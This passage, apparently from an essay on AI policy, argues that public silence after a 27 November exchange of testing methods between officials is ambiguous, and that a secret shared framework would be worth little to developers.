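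The sceptics' claim is easier to confirm by mistake, because public silence could mean either that cooperation failed or that it was kept secret. Officials may have exchanged testing methods on 27 November without telling anyone. But developers can't follow a shared framework they can't read, so a secret success would be worth rather little here, unlike in military signalling.
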